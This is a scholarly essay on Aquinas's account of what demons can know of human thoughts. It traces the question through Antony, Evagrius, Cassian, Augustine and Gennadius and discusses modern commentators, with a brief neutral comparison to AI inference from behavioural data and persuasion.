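# What demons can know of human minds in Aquinas, and the comparison with AI persuasion

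## What demons are in Aquinas, and why their knowledge of thoughts was a question

Thomas Aquinas (about 1225–1274) was an Italian Dominican friar and the best-known theologian of the medieval Latin Church. He wrote at some length about demons, including how much they know of what people think. He held that a demon cannot read a human thought directly but can infer a great deal from a person's body, character and past conduct. It can also tempt a person by stirring up imagination and emotion, but it cannot force a choice.

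The teaching appears mainly in the *Summa Theologiae*, a theology textbook that Aquinas left unfinished at his death, and *On Evil*, a set of university disputations from the same period of his life. Both consist of short articles, each titled with a question. Aquinas first lists arguments for the answer he will reject, then cites an authority for the other side, gives his own answer and replies to the arguments one by one. Some of his most exact remarks about demons are in those replies.

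### Angels and demons

For Aquinas, a demon is a kind of angel. According to the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, the Hebrew word behind "angel" first meant a messenger, and biblical angels carry God's messages, protect nations and travellers, and praise God in his court. Early Christian writers found a rival view in Greek philosophy, where Plato's demons were good spirits who carried prayers up to the gods and commands down to mortals. Augustine (354–430), the North African bishop whom Aquinas often cites, did much to establish the Christian view in the West. In that view, angels are creatures who made a final choice for or against God at the beginning of history, and the evil angels are those who chose against him.

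Aquinas argues in *The Substance of Angels Considered Absolutely*, a part of the *Summa*, that an angel has no body and no matter of any kind. He reasons that God makes things by understanding and willing, so a complete universe must contain creatures that understand. He adds that understanding cannot be the act of a body, because every body is limited to a particular place and time. Human beings also understand, so the argument does not quite prove that there must be minds without bodies, but Aquinas could also rely on Scripture.

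An angel has no body, so it has no eyes, no imagination and no emotions in the ordinary sense. In *On Evil*, Aquinas says that angels have only two powers, intellect and will. The intellect grasps what things are and judges what is true, while the will wants what the intellect presents as good, and chooses. An angel knows things through forms that God gave it when he created it, not by looking. When something new comes to exist that matches one of those forms, the angel knows it. In this sense a demon can gather long experience, though it has no senses.

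A demon is an angel that turned against God. Aquinas denies that any angel was bad from the start, arguing in *On Evil* that every nature inclines to some good. A human being can have an inborn leaning towards a vice, such as a hot temper, because bodily desire can pull against reason. An angel has no bodily desire, so the demons must have become evil by will. Aquinas thinks they wanted something good in itself and suited to them, but wanted more of it than belonged to their rank, without regard to God's wisdom. He argues in *Whether the demons' intellect is darkened by privation of the knowledge* that they kept their natural intellect whole after the fall, because a mind without parts has no part to lose. They now use it against human beings, whose progress they try to hold back out of envy, as he writes in a passage that Courtney Roby introduces in *On the Wickedness of Demons*.

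### The powers of the human mind

More goes on in a human mind. Suppose a man at supper remembers a neighbour calling him a thief in the market last week.

The memory began with the senses. He heard the word and saw the neighbour's face, and what Aquinas calls the common sense brought sound and sight together and made him aware that he was hearing and seeing. His imagination kept what he sensed as images (Latin *phantasmata*), the likenesses that sensation leaves behind. In *Whether the interior senses are suitably distinguished?*, Aquinas compares the imagination to a storehouse. A person can also combine the stored images to picture things that never happened. Anyone who has seen gold and a mountain can picture a golden mountain, and the man at supper can picture his neighbour repeating the insult to the whole village.

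Recognising an insult takes more than hearing a noise and seeing a face. Aquinas observes that a sheep runs from a wolf because it perceives an enemy, and enmity has no colour or shape. Human beings perceive such harm and usefulness by comparing particular cases, and the physicians of the time placed this power in the middle of the head. Memory stores these perceptions, together with the awareness that what was perceived is past. People can also search their memory step by step, as the man does when he tries to work out who else was there.

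Now the man grows angry. Anger is a passion, which in Aquinas means a movement of sensory desire that has a bodily change as part of it. An eye can see something red without turning red, but the definition of anger that Aquinas quotes in *The subject of the soul's passions* is "a kindling of the blood about the heart". In *De veritate* (*On Truth*), Aquinas explains that this heat prepares the heart to carry out whatever the desire inclines towards. The man's face may flush and his pulse quicken, and from bodily signs like these someone else can infer what he feels or thinks.

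In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas holds that the sensory part of the soul works through bodily organs. People see with the eye and hear with the ear, and imagination and passion also depend on organs, but understanding and willing do not take place in any organ.

The man uses his intellect to grasp what an insult is and to judge whether this one was unjust. He does so by means of an intelligible form (Latin *species*), the likeness by which an intellect understands a kind of thing. He has had the form of injustice for years and keeps it even while he sleeps, but he is actually thinking only when he uses it. Aquinas says this use depends on the will, since people think with what they know when they want to.

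The intellect still depends on the body. One objector in *On Evil* (*Quaestiones disputatae de malo*) points out that damage to the organ of imagination stops all thought. Aquinas accepts that people in this life always need an image in order to think, even about God. The man cannot weigh the wrong his neighbour did him without a mental picture, but he could use the same picture equally well to plan revenge or to work out how to make peace.

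His will determines which of these he does. According to *On Evil*, people cannot help wanting to be happy and wanting whatever they think is indispensable to happiness, but they can choose whether to want anything else. Revenge looks better to an angry man than to a calm one, but his anger only prompts him, and he can still choose whether to act on it.

Organs matter here because demons know the physical world extremely well. Whatever happens in an organ is a physical event, so a demon can in principle find out a good deal about the man's images and his anger. His judgement that the neighbour wronged him and his decision to let the matter drop are not events in his heart or head, so a demon that knew every movement of his blood would still have to infer them. But a demon is an immaterial mind and might perceive immaterial things directly. To rule that out, Aquinas needed a further argument,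 which rests on the claim that thinking depends on the will.

### Why the question was open

Two biblical texts seemed to settle the question. In Jeremiah 17:9 we read, "The heart is perverse above all things, and unsearchable; who can know it?", and in the next verse God replies that he searches it. In 1 Corinthians 2:11 Paul asks who knows what is in a person except that person's own spirit. Christian writers used the phrase "secrets of the heart" for the actual thoughts and choices that a person has not revealed, with "heart" meaning the inner self rather than the bodily organ. Jeremiah names God as the one who knows these secrets, while Paul names the person, and Aquinas accepts both. In *Whether angels know secret thoughts?*, his main treatment of the subject in the *Summa*, he concludes from Jeremiah that reading hearts belongs to God alone, and therefore not to angels.

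Some evidence also seemed to show that demons do know human thoughts. Augustine had written that by the surest signs demons do disclose them, and an objector in *On Evil* argues that nobody can truly disclose what he does not know. Augustine also told of a philosopher who appeared to a man in a dream and solved a problem that had been puzzling him. If a demon staged the dream, it had apparently got the solution from the philosopher's memory. Aquinas replies that the demon might have known the solution itself or learned from outward signs what the philosopher knew, and that the visitor might have been a good angel.

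Temptation also led people to suspect that demons could see into minds. They believed that demons fit their temptations to the person, so that a man with a quick temper finds himself thinking about insults and a greedy one about money. Aquinas gives a different explanation in *Whether to tempt is proper to the devil?*. To tempt is to make trial of something in order to find out about it. Demons know what people do outwardly, but God alone knows the inward disposition that makes a person more prone to one vice than another. So the devil tempts people to discover their disposition, and then tempts them to the vice he has found. On this account, a demon who cannot see inside a person can still aim his temptations well, so well-aimed temptations do not prove that demons read minds.

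The harder difficulty came from Aquinas's own theory of angels. *On Evil* lists seventeen arguments that demons know our thoughts, and several start from premises he accepts. Pope Gregory the Great had written that people cannot see into one another because their minds sit in vessels of clay, not glass, but clay would not obstruct a mind without a body. Aquinas grants that a higher intellect can fully grasp the forms in a lower one, and an angel's intellect is higher than ours, so a demon can know the intelligible forms stored in the soul of the man at supper. It even understands the nature of the human soul better than he does. It seems odd, then, that the demon should not know what the man is thinking about, when this is obvious to the man himself.

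Aquinas distinguishes two ways of knowing a thought. One is to know it through its effects, as friends do when they see a man's face change and doctors do when they take his pulse. Demons are far better at this than any human being. The other is to know the thought directly, as it is in the mind. Augustine, reviewing his works late in life, had left open whether demons rely on bodily signs too faint for us to perceive or on some spiritual power. Aquinas concluded that they can read the signs but cannot know thoughts directly.

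### Knowing a mind and moving it

What a demon can know of a mind is easily confused with what it can do to that mind. In *An objection, as to how we ought to believe that devils see*, a chapter of the monk John Cassian's fifth-century *Conferences*, a speaker named Germanus finds it absurd to say that demons cannot see our thoughts, when demons suggest so many of them. He assumes that whoever puts a thought into a mind can also see it there.

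The assumption that knowing a mind and influencing it go together is doubtful even between human beings. Someone who pushes an anonymous letter under a door may enrage the reader without learning how the reader reacted, and a doctor who feels a racing pulse may know that a patient is afraid but be unable to calm him. Similarly, a demon might make the man remember the insult at supper without knowing whether he is brooding on it or forgiving it. It might also see that he is furious but be unable to make him strike anyone.

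Aquinas discusses what demons can know of a mind and how they can move it in different articles. In *On the Activities of Angels*, another text that Roby introduces, he broadly holds that angels, good or bad, can arouse passions and through them incline the will, which always stays free to agree or resist. In *Of The Cause Of Sin, As Regards The Devil*, also from the *Summa*, he writes that the devil causes sin only by persuading people or by setting something desirable in front of them. Each power helps the other, since a demon that knows a man's weak point can tempt him more effectively, and it learns more about him from how he responds to each temptation.

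People now ask both questions about artificial intelligence. Companies hold large stores of behavioural data, which record what people do, write, buy, watch or say. Software uses these data to infer people's traits and predict their conduct, which raises the question of how close such inference comes to knowing what someone thinks. Chatbots also advise and argue with people one at a time, which has led to talk of superhuman persuasion, meaning the ability to change beliefs or actions more effectively than skilled humans do. The term is useful only if one specifies which humans, since a volunteer typing arguments for a small fee and a professional negotiator set very different standards.

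## Early Christian writers on demons as observers of conduct, about 350 to 500

The idea that demons learn about people by watching them is about nine hundred years older than Aquinas. It developed among the monks of the Egyptian desert, who lived alone or in small groups and blamed demons for many of the thoughts that distracted them from prayer. These monks had practical reasons to care what demons could find out. A monk might start to take demons' advice if he thought they knew the future, or despair of resisting them if he thought they saw his every thought.

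### Antony and the travellers

Athanasius, the bishop of Alexandria, wrote a life of the hermit Antony, the *Vita S. Antoni*, between 356 and 362. In a long speech to other monks, Antony discusses demons that seem to foretell the future. A demon tells a monk that some of the brethren will visit him in a few days, and they do. Antony explains that the demon saw the visitors set out and got there before them (chapter 31, printed in English by the Bibliothek der Kirchenväter). A man on horseback can announce the arrival of a traveller on foot in the same way, and Antony adds that a boy who runs fast could too.

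These demons have finer bodies than ours, which is why they travel so quickly. According to a note to the translation, this picture is not typical of Athanasius, though Origen and other early writers have something like it. Antony says that only God knows things that do not yet exist. The demons do not know whether a man in the Thebaid, in southern Egypt, will walk until he starts, and if he then turns back, their prediction proves false.

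Antony is talking about the future here and does not ask whether demons can see thoughts. But the traveller presumably decided to go before he set out, and in Antony's account the demons learn of the journey only once he is moving. Antony thinks they announce visitors to win the monks' trust and ruin them later, and he advises the monks to take no notice even when the visitors arrive.

### Evagrius and the signs of a passion

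Evagrius of Pontus (about 345–399), a theologian who became a monk in Egypt, was more interested in what happens to a monk alone in his cell. His *Praktikos* is a manual of a hundred short chapters on fighting the passions. It lists eight kinds of tempting thought: gluttony, sexual immorality, love of money, sadness, anger, *acedia* (a weary restlessness), vainglory and pride. In his account, demons cause many of these thoughts, though not all. The Gifford Archives text on Evagrius interprets the thoughts as first stirrings that come before the emotion itself. Evagrius says that people cannot decide whether such thoughts will trouble them, but can decide whether the thoughts linger and whether they arouse a passion.

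A demon that has suggested a thought therefore does not know what the monk will do with it. According to chapter 47, it learns from a word he says or a movement of his body whether he has kept the thought and is ready to act on it, or has rejected it. Only God, who made the mind, knows it directly.

Evagrius says in chapter 44 that when demons are losing, they withdraw for a while, watch which virtue the monk is neglecting, and then rush to attack him through that weakness. The demon of gloominess sets its trap where it sees a person's inclinations leading. A monk who is fond of something on earth will be sad to lose it, so the demon can tell from his attachments where he is vulnerable.

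Evagrius wanted the monk to observe the demons in return. In chapter 50 he tells the monk to note when his tempting thoughts grow stronger or weaker, when they come, and which demon tends to follow which. Travellers who visited Evagrius in the late fourth century said that experience had made him skilled in discerning thoughts. In their account, quoted in the Guide to Evagrius Ponticus, he also warned them against drinking too much water, because demons often settle in well-watered places. Evagrius does not spell it out, but the monk has an advantage over the demon because he is aware of his own thoughts, while the demon must infer them from his words and movements.

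### Cassian's thieves

John Cassian (about 360–435) lived among the Egyptian monks before he settled in Marseille, and he took much from Evagrius. He wrote his *Conferences* as conversations with famous abbots. In *Conference 7*, his companion Germanus, whose objection about suggested thoughts was mentioned earlier, questions an abbot named Serenus.

Germanus first asks in chapter 9 how demons can be so closely united with a soul that they speak to it unnoticed and see its thoughts. Serenus denies that they are united in this way. He says in chapter 10 that a spirit can come close to another spirit and persuade it, but cannot get inside it. His reason, given in chapter 13, is that angels, demons and human souls all have bodies of some kind, much finer than flesh, and only God has none. He argues that only a being without a body can pass through every other mind and see its innermost parts.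 Aquinas could not use this argument because he held that angels and demons have no bodies.

Germanus objects that possessed people say things they do not know, apparently because a demon has taken over the soul and is speaking through it. Serenus replies in chapter 12 that the demon has seized the parts of the body through which the soul works and is weighing them down. Wine, fever and extreme cold can confuse a person in a similar way without entering the soul.

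Chapter 15 contains his main account of what demons know. They cannot reach thoughts that have not yet come out of the depths of the soul. Even when they suggested the thought themselves, they have to learn from outward signs whether the monk has accepted it. If they suggest gluttony and the monk then looks up anxiously at the window or the sun, or asks what time it is, they know he has let the greed in. If they suggest lust, they look for disturbance in his body, and they also notice if he stays calm and does not groan as he should. Anger and grief show when he pants, sighs silently or changes colour. Serenus finds none of this surprising, since clever men can often tell a person's state of mind from his face and bearing, and demons are cleverer than men.

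In chapter 16 he compares the demons with thieves. Some thieves who break into a house at night scatter fine sand to find valuables they cannot see. The sand tinkles when it lands on metal, and they can tell from the sound which metal it has hit. In the same way, demons scatter evil suggestions over a person, watch for a bodily reaction, and recognise from it what the person has stored up inside.

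The thieves make something happen and learn from the result, which avoids a difficulty that a mere observer would have. Evagrius also describes a monk who keeps looking out of his window at the sun to see how long it is until three o'clock, and he blames *acedia*, not gluttony. Because three o'clock was the monks' usual hour for eating, a demon that had only watched could not easily tell whether the monk was hungry, bored or expecting a visitor. A demon that had suggested food a moment earlier would have better grounds for thinking he was hungry, because it would know what it had done and see what followed. It would also learn something if the monk did not react, just as the thief learns that there is probably no gold in a corner where the sand falls silently.

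Serenus also says in chapter 17 that each demon specialises in one sin, and in chapter 19 that demons attack by turns, since nobody can be swollen with spiritual pride and humiliated by gluttony at the same time. A monk therefore faces one main suggestion at a time. If he reacts, the demons could more easily tell which suggestion caused the reaction, though Serenus does not make this connection himself.

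Serenus's comparison of demons to thieves exaggerates how certain the demons can be. Gold always rings when sand hits it, but a monk can keep his face still, or look at the sun for a reason unrelated to the demon. Serenus insists in chapter 8 that demons can only incite and that people can refuse. Yet he says that the thieves gain certain knowledge, and he writes as if the demons did too. It would be safer to say that demons get good evidence of which vice a person is prone to. Serenus says that they then entice each person by the fault they have seen him yield to. Aquinas's devil similarly tempts people in order to discover their disposition.

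### Augustine changes his mind

Christians destroyed the great temple of Serapis in Alexandria in 391 or 392, and a pagan oracle had apparently predicted it. A group of Christian laymen asked Augustine how the prediction was possible if the pagan gods were only demons. He answered in *On the Divination of Demons*, which he wrote between about 406 and 410 (translated by Mattias Gassman, 2020).

Like Antony, Augustine believes that demons have fine bodies, made of air, which account for their sharp senses and speed. They also live far longer than we do and so have much more experience. He does not think this makes them better than human beings. A hunting dog can smell an animal that its master cannot find, and people say an eagle can see a fish under the waves from high in the air, but nobody thinks this makes dogs or eagles superior to us.

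In section 5.9 Augustine lists the ways demons predict things. Sometimes they announce what they are about to do themselves. They can spoil the air and cause an epidemic, or persuade wicked people to commit a crime, knowing their habits well enough to be certain that they will agree. At other times demons read natural signs, as a doctor does when he foresees an illness that his patient does not suspect. They also learn "with complete ease" what people are planning. They hear some plans spoken aloud and detect others from signs that the mind produces in the body while the person is still only thinking.

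Augustine argues from ordinary experience that demons can detect thoughts through the body. Other people can see agitation on a person's face, so it should not be hard to believe that calmer thoughts also leave bodily signs, which our dull senses miss and the demons' sharp ones catch. This goes further than Evagrius or Cassian, whose demons want to know whether a monk has given in to greed or anger. Augustine's demons can apparently follow a quiet train of thought. His argument is also weaker here, because an angry man's red face shows that anger affects the body, but not that a plan to visit Carthage next month does, let alone in a way that would let an observer work out where he means to go.

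O'Neill (2011), in *You have been in Afghanistan, I perceive*, argues that for Augustine demons' knowledge differs from ours only in degree. The title is what Sherlock Holmes says to Dr Watson when they first meet. Watson was astonished until he heard that Holmes had noticed his tanned face, pale wrists and stiff left arm. On this view, a demon's insight is just as natural and just as fallible. Augustine says that demons make mistakes about nature, as doctors, sailors and farmers do, and that God sometimes upsets their plans with an unexpected order.

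Augustine returned to the question in book 12 of his commentary on Genesis, which he finished in about 415. According to its heading in the French translation, *De la Genèse au sens littéral*, chapter 17 concerns how demons learn of the images impressed on the mind. This is harder to explain than what a demon can tell from a face, because an image in the mind is not visible. Augustine still thought it certain that demons had disclosed people's thoughts, and an objector in Aquinas's *On Evil* later quotes this remark about "the surest signs".

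The same chapter describes several strange visions, including one by a man Augustine had known who foretold a woman's death while in a frenzy. The man spoke of her death as something he remembered. He kept saying that she was dead and that he had seen her funeral go by along a certain route, though she was in perfect health at the time. Skill at reading faces would hardly explain this case.

In 426 or 427, near the end of his life, Augustine reviewed his books and wrote down what he wanted to correct in the *Retractations*. He admits there that in *On the Divination of Demons* he had spoken about a very obscure subject more boldly than he should have. The passage is 2.30 in the numbering that Aquinas uses and 2.56 in the translation that O'Neill quotes.

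He still holds that demons come to know people's thoughts, which he says experience has shown, but he is no longer confident about how they do it. He had earlier explained it by faint bodily signs. He does not call that explanation false, but he now allows that demons may use a spiritual power instead. He concludes that people can find out which it is only with the greatest difficulty, or not at all.

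Augustine does not describe this spiritual power. It might be direct reading of minds or something more limited, such as seeing an image in a person's mind without knowing what the person makes of it. O'Neill calls the power supernatural, but the passage he quotes does not go that far. A power can be spiritual and still belong to a demon by nature. According to the abstract of *Demonic Phenomena*, a chapter on Augustine, Augustine's demons know bodily things only from the outside and have no power over human understanding or will. That fits *On the Divination of Demons* well, but in the *Retractations* Augustine is no longer sure that demons are confined to what bodies reveal. Aquinas quotes both works in the *Summa* and decides against direct reading.

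### Gennadius and the medieval schools

Two generations later, Gennadius, a priest in Cassian's city of Marseille, wrote in *On Church Dogmas* that the devil does not see the inner thoughts of the soul. This rules out reading thoughts directly, but not inferring them from bodily signs.

Gennadius is so brief partly because of the kind of book he was writing. Bible Portal's *Gennadius (11) Massiliensis Presbyter of Marseilles* describes it as a profession of faith that also names people who had denied one article or another. Such a book states doctrines and has little room to argue for them. Gennadius believed that even people still alive at Christ's return would have to die, but he acknowledged that equally learned Catholics thought otherwise. He expresses no such doubt about the devil and our thoughts.

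*On Church Dogmas* may date from the 490s. Gennadius lists among his own writings a letter about his creed that he sent to Gelasius, who became pope in 492. The book is also titled as a letter on his faith, so the two may be the same work.

Medieval theologians often read the book as Augustine's. According to the biographical entry *Gennadius*, people wrongly attributed it to him, and some editors printed it among his works. The mistake gave the sentence about the devil far more authority than it would have had coming from a priest of Marseille. Readers who trusted the attribution also had two different answers from Augustine, a flat denial in this book and an open question in the *Retractations*.

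In *On Evil*, Aquinas cites Gennadius's *On Church Dogmas* against the view that demons know our thoughts. But Gennadius gave no reason why a demon could not see a thought, and Cassian's reason depended on demons having bodies.

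## Aquinas on why no creature can read a thought directly

Aquinas needed a reason that would hold even for minds without bodies. He worked on it in *On Truth* (late 1250s), the first part of the *Summa Theologiae* (late 1260s), and *On Evil*, whose articles on demons date from about 1270. Each time he argues that people think of something when they want to, and that no creature can see into the will. His explanation of why the will is hidden from creatures changes from one text to the next.

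Aquinas asks about angels in general in *On Truth* and the *Summa*, and about demons specifically only in *On Evil*. This makes little difference to the argument, because he believes that demons kept their natural intellect when they fell.

### Why angels cannot see into the will

In *On Truth* (question 8, article 13), Aquinas says that angels know things through forms that God gave them, which are likenesses of things in nature, such as horses, fevers and human souls. But the movement of a person's will has no natural cause, since only God can act on the will itself. An angel therefore has no form that matches it.

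Aquinas then argues that a person uses a stored form only when his will turns his mind to it. The man at supper is thinking about injustice because he has turned his mind to it. A demon cannot see him do this, so it cannot see the thought either.

Casey (1989), in *Angelic Interiority*, considers the argument valid and asks why anyone should accept its premises. One premise is that angels' forms cover only natural things, and Casey admits that his explanation does little more than repeat it. The other is that no natural cause moves the will. Casey thinks the argument depends mainly on this premise, and that Aquinas made the claim to protect human freedom. If natural causes controlled the will, people would not choose freely, whereas God can influence the will without taking away its freedom.

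Aquinas holds that angels can sometimes know what people think. God can show a thought to the good angels, who see him. Demons do not see God, but Aquinas says in *De malo* (*On Evil*) that higher spirits reveal some things to them. Angels can also infer thoughts from changes in a person's body or moral state. Someone who dwells on a wicked thought becomes worse, and an angel can detect the change. But many different thoughts could have caused it, so the angel knows only in general terms what he was thinking.

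In the *Summa* article *Whether angels know secret thoughts?*, Aquinas argues that a rational creature is subject to God alone, because God is what it ultimately desires, and that only God can act within it. So only God knows what is in its will and what depends only on its will. Aquinas adds that whether anyone actually considers anything depends entirely on the will. He no longer relies here on the kind of forms that angels have.

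In the text that Roby introduces, Aquinas says that an angel can still incline the will from outside by arousing a passion. A demon that had made the man angry would know that revenge now attracted him. But it would not have acted within his will, and could not tell directly whether he had decided to take revenge.

In the *Summa*, Aquinas says that no creature can directly read the affections of the will either, such as a settled love or hatred. These differ from the passions that heat the blood. A man may still be flushed with anger after he has forgiven his neighbour, and a demon might see the anger but not the forgiveness.

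Pope Gregory wrote that after the resurrection people will be as evident to one another as each is to himself, and Christ said that they will then be like the angels. An objector in the *Summa* infers that angels can already see into one another's consciences. Aquinas replies that people cannot now know each other's thoughts because their bodies are in the way and because the will keeps its secrets. At the resurrection bodies will cease to be an obstacle, and will even shine in a way that shows how much grace and glory a soul has. But the will can still keep its secrets, as the wills of angels do now.

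### The argument in *On Evil*

Aquinas gives his fullest version in *On Evil* (question 16, article 8). He takes up the question that Augustine had left open and tries to settle it:

1. Having a form in the mind is different from using it. To use a form is to think, and only in God are the form and the thinking the same thing.
2. A higher intellect can fully know the forms in a lower one. Angels understand through more universal forms than ours, so good and bad angels alike can know the forms in a human mind.
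3. The use of a form depends on the will. Aquinas quotes Averroes, the twelfth-century commentator on Aristotle, who defined a habit as something a person uses when he wishes.
4. Only God can move the will from within. The will's proper object is good in general, not any particular good thing, and the source of all good is God.
5. When a higher cause moves something directly, only that cause and the thing it moves can know of the movement. A lower cause cannot.

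He concludes that only God and the person himself know the movement of the person's will and the thoughts that depend on it.

Aquinas can still admit that a demon knows everything the man at supper has ever learned, but not that it knows which part of this the man is thinking about now. Similarly, someone who had read every book in the man's house would not know from that which one he is reading tonight.

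Aquinas illustrates the claim about higher and lower causes with the example of a citizen under an official who serves a king. If the king gives the citizen an order directly, the two of them know about it but the official does not. The king represents God, the official represents an angel or demon, and the citizen represents a human being.

Aquinas holds that only God and the person himself know a thought. In the *Summa*, he quotes Paul on the person's own knowledge, but his argument explains only why God knows. In *On Evil*, he cites Jeremiah and Paul and then gives one reason for both texts. God knows the thought because he moves the person's will, and the person knows it because the will God moves is his own.

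One objector argues that a demon should know our thoughts better than we do, since thoughts are in the soul and it knows our souls better. Aquinas agrees that a demon knows better what a soul is. It sees this at once, while human beings have to work it out from what their souls do. A demon even understands better what human thinking is. But a person finds out that he is thinking by experiencing his own acts, which the demon does not experience. Similarly, a dentist may know far more than a patient about toothache without knowing that this patient's tooth has just started to hurt.

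### Forms and images that serve many thoughts

In *On Truth*, Aquinas argues that seeing the form in a person's intellect would not reveal the person's thought. An objector claims that whoever sees an intellect should see the form that gives it its present shape, and thus its thought, just as whoever sees a body sees its shape. Aquinas replies that a person can think many different things by means of one form. With the form of a human being, for example, someone can think that people are mortal or that they laugh. Even if a demon saw that a man's intellect had taken on the form of injustice, it would not know whether he was thinking that his neighbour had wronged him or that he had wronged his neighbour.

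This answer is better than the one Aquinas gives to a similar objection in *On Evil*, where he says that a demon can see our forms but not how we use them. An opponent could reply that a form in use must differ from a form at rest, as a burning lamp differs from an unlit one, and that a demon with a clear view of the form should notice the difference. Aquinas's remark that eyes cannot see every bodily form, since an owl cannot see sunlight, does not answer this objection. Sunlight is too bright for the owl, but he does not believe that human thoughts are too bright for demons. The reply in *On Truth* avoids the problem because, on that account, a demon might know which form is in use and still not know the thought.

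Images raise a harder problem. The imagination has a bodily organ, demons know bodily things, and Aquinas accepts that people in this life never think without an image. Some people had apparently suggested, as a compromise, that demons know thoughts that involve images but not purely speculative ones. An objector in *On Evil* points out that even speculative thoughts involve images, so demons who see our images should know everything we think.

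Aquinas agrees that people use images when they think, even about God. They think of God as the cause of things they can picture, as surpassing those things, or as lacking their limitations. Aquinas adds that not all knowledge comes from images, since God reveals some of it. But he does not explain in that reply why a demon that sees the image fails to learn the thought.

Aquinas had already answered this in the earlier texts. In *On Truth* he says that reason can use the same images to direct thought to different objects, and in the *Summa* that the intellect and will are not subject to the imagination but can use it in various ways. The man at supper who pictures his neighbour's red face may be thinking about the insult, his neighbour's health, or whether he provoked the quarrel himself. Someone who pictures a triangle may be thinking about that triangle, all triangles, or the Trinity.

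Seeing the images would still help a demon a good deal. If it saw the neighbour's face, it would know that the man was probably not doing arithmetic. If the next images were of the neighbour's door, a dark street and an axe, it would have strong grounds for suspecting that he was planning a murder. It could be wrong, because he might fear that someone else would attack the neighbour. Aquinas's reply shows that an image does not settle what someone is thinking, but a series of images could still leave a demon with little doubt.

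*On Truth* contains a further argument from the demons' behaviour. Aquinas quotes Augustine as saying that demons would not tempt a man if they could clearly see the thoughts that arise from his virtues. Presumably they would not bother to tempt someone they could see would resist. A demon might have other reasons for trying, such as spite, so this is weak evidence about what demons can see.

### Images that reason controls

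In the *Summa*, Aquinas also limits what angels know of the imagination. An animal does not control its desires, which follow a bodily impression or some other outside cause. An angel that knows the state of a dog's body can therefore know what the dog wants and imagines. The same holds for human beings when their bodies determine what they desire or imagine. If the man pictures bread because he has not eaten all day, a demon can learn this from the state of his stomach.

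A baker planning tomorrow's work may picture bread on purpose. Aquinas says that angels do not necessarily know the movements of imagination and sensory desire insofar as will and reason cause them. He cites Aristotle's view that the lower part of the soul has some share in reason because it obeys reason.

The limit is puzzling, because the image of bread is in a bodily organ in both cases. If a demon knows what is happening in the organ, it should be able to see the baker's deliberate image as easily as the hungry man's. Aquinas may mean only that the demon cannot predict the deliberate image or tell why it is there, which would fit his general view that angels know bodily things. Or he may mean that the demon can fail to see the image itself, but then he would need to explain how an event in a bodily organ could be hidden from it. His conclusion does not depend on which he means, since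 he goes on to say that an angel would not know a person's thoughts even if it knew everything in his imagination.

### Attention and the object of a thought

Therese Cory, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, wrote a chapter about the article in *On Evil*. Its title, *Attention, intentionality, and mind-reading in Aquinas's De malo, q. 16, a. 8* (2015), connects the question about demons with attention and intentionality, which modern philosophers also discuss. Intentionality is the feature of a thought that makes it about something.

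Attention is close to what Aquinas calls the use of a form. Reichberg (2024), in *Toward a Thomistic Theory of Attention*, says that for Aquinas every finite mind must be selective, because it cannot consider everything at once. Animals, human beings and angels all give some things priority over others. Reichberg also finds that Aquinas sometimes uses attention to mean the exact angle from which someone considers a thing. A demon that saw only the form of injustice in a man's mind would not know whether the man was attending to it, or from what angle.

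Cory developed her account of intentionality in a 2025 symposium. In the abstracts of *Intentionality in Medieval Philosophy* (Cory and Taieb 2025), the two disagree about how good Aquinas's theory is, but both distinguish an object's presence in thought from the mind's being directed at it. *Presences and Directednesses* (Taieb 2025) summarises Cory's view in more detail. On her reading, the feature that makes an animal a cat also makes a thought a thought of cats, which explains how cats become present in thinking. The mind is directed at them because it strives to become like them, as someone copying a model is guided by it.

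Cory's distinction suggests that a demon would not know what the man's mind is directed towards. The stored form of injustice makes it possible for him to think about injustice, but it does not direct his mind towards his neighbour or anyone else. The distinction does not fit *On Evil* exactly, because what Cory calls presence already belongs to actual thinking, while a stored form only makes that presence possible.

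Taieb objects that the idea of striving to be like an object confuses a mind's being directed at something with its thought matching something real. A person's mind can be directed at something that does not exist, as when he hallucinates a cup. Taieb thinks that two later scholastics, Hervaeus Natalis and Peter Auriol, distinguished the two more clearly than Aquinas did.

If Taieb is right that they are different, a demon's knowledge of the world would be less useful than one might expect. It could check the man's beliefs against what happened in the market. But if the man is imagining an apology that his neighbour never made, the demon could not discover this from any fact about the neighbour.

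### Whether minds without bodies should be open to one another

Howard Kainz, who wrote a monograph on Aquinas's angels, thinks the doctrine is inconsistent. Aquinas says an angel knows itself perfectly because it has no matter to obscure it. Other angels have no matter either, so it is hard to see why the angel should not be equally clear to them. Kainz suspects that Aquinas has given the angel something that works like a body, since others see its nature from outside while its thoughts stay hidden within. But having something like a body would make it hard to explain why the angel is so clear to itself.

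Casey replies that a body is sufficient to hide a thought but not necessary. Both the body and the will protect human thoughts, while only the will protects an angel's. He also checked the passage where, according to Kainz, Aquinas compares an angel's nature to a body, and found nothing there to support Kainz's claim.

Casey's reply depends on a distinction between what an angel is and what it does. Angels know one another's natures through the forms God gave them. But Aquinas writes in *On Truth* that an angel's particular acts belong to it as an individual, and that another angel cannot know them just by knowing what kind of being it is. To share a thought, an angel has to direct it to another angel by an act of will. Aquinas calls this speech, though it involves no sound. Human beings also have to put the thought into words or other signs that the senses can perceive.

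This answers part of Kainz's objection, because an angel's acts may not be visible even if nothing blocks the view of its nature. But Casey himself acknowledges that we still have to explain how a will can keep anything private in a being without matter.

An objector in *On Evil* makes the same point. The will cannot hide a thought by removing it, because then the person would not be thinking it. It cannot hide a thought by moving it further away, because distance does not prevent an angel from knowing things. Nor can it put something in front of the thought, because nothing in the soul is hidden from a demon. Aquinas accepts all of this and replies that the will hides thoughts only in the sense that they are hidden because they come from it.

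So a person's thoughts are hidden from demons even if he makes no effort to conceal them and does not know that demons exist. The remark in the *Summa* that the will "shuts up its secrets" suggests that the will acts to keep them hidden, but the reply in *On Evil* corrects that impression. The reply does not explain why a thought should be hidden because it comes from the will, so Aquinas has to rely on his main argument for that.

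Aquinas also argues, in *The Speech Of The Angels*, another part of the *Summa*, that an angel's mind is not defective if it doesn't know what other minds are thinking. An intellect is perfect if it knows the truth about things, and knowing what somebody else happens to will or think is no part of that perfection. This explains why demons don't need such knowledge, but not why they can't have it.

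### How much the argument proves

The weakest part of the argument in *On Evil* is the claim that only a mover and the thing it moves can know of the movement. People often know an effect without knowing its cause, as sailors knew the tides long before anyone could explain them. A demon might likewise see a man's thought even if it cannot see what moves his will.

The comparison with the official does not remove this difficulty. The official knows nothing of the king's order because nobody told him and he was not there when the king gave it, but he could have listened behind the door. The comparison therefore illustrates how a subordinate can be ignorant of what his superior does, but it does not prove that he must be. It also makes God look like a king who dictates each thought, whereas Aquinas believes that people choose particular goods for themselves.

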